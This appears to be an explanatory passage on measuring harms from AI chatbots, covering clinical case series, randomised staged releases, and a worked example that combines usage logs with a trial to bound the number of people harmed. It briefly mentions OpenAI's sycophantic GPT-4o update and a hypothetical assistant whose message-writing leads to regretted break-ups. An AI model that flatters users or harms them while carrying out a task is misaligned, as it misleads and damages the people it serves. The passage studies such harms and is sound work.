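In a clinical case series, doctors describe several patients with a similar problem. They can find out whether the symptoms began before heavy chatbot use and whether they eased when the patient stopped. A case series is therefore stronger evidence of a causal link than a complaint, though patients may recover or relapse for other reasons. Doctors also see only the people who seek treatment.

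In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and watches for problems before expanding access. If it chooses those users at random, the people still waiting form a comparison group. Detecting a rise in a serious harm from one to two cases per 10,000 people would take about 240,000 people per group, which is feasible only for a company with a very large product. The company would also have to keep the groups separate long enough for the harm to appear. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update the day after it began. Because people may not tell the chatbot what happened to them, the company would also need to survey users or, with their consent, use their health records.

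### Combining the evidence

Experiments and logs can together set a much tighter limit on harm than either can alone. The number of people harmed through a particular behaviour is

users × share of users exposed to the behaviour × added risk for those exposed.

Suppose a company worries that its assistant causes break-ups that people regret by writing their messages to their partners. The company has 100 million users, and linked logs from each account show that one in 1,000, or 100,000 people, use the assistant this way. In a trial, 300 people do the same for a month and none has a break-up they regret. The trial alone gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%. Applied to every user, that would be a million people a month, but only 100,000 users are exposed, so the bound is 1,000 people a month.

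This calculation assumes that the participants were as easily influenced as the people who choose to use the assistant this way, which is doubtful. It also covers only one route to harm, so if long evenings with the assistant damage relationships too, it leaves those cases out.

Incident reports and case series can help with the second problem by revealing behaviours that nobody had thought to test. Researchers can then search the logs to see how often the behaviour occurs and who encounters it, and run an experiment on a milder version. They can also use a randomised staged release to check whether the predicted harm appears. Outsiders should do at least some of this work, because a company that chooses the search terms, the outcome and the bound can easily miss harms it would prefer not to find.

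Each source can also reveal gaps in the others. If most serious incidents involve conversations lasting several hours, null results from ten-minute chats are weak evidence about such incidents, and the next trial needs longer sessions.
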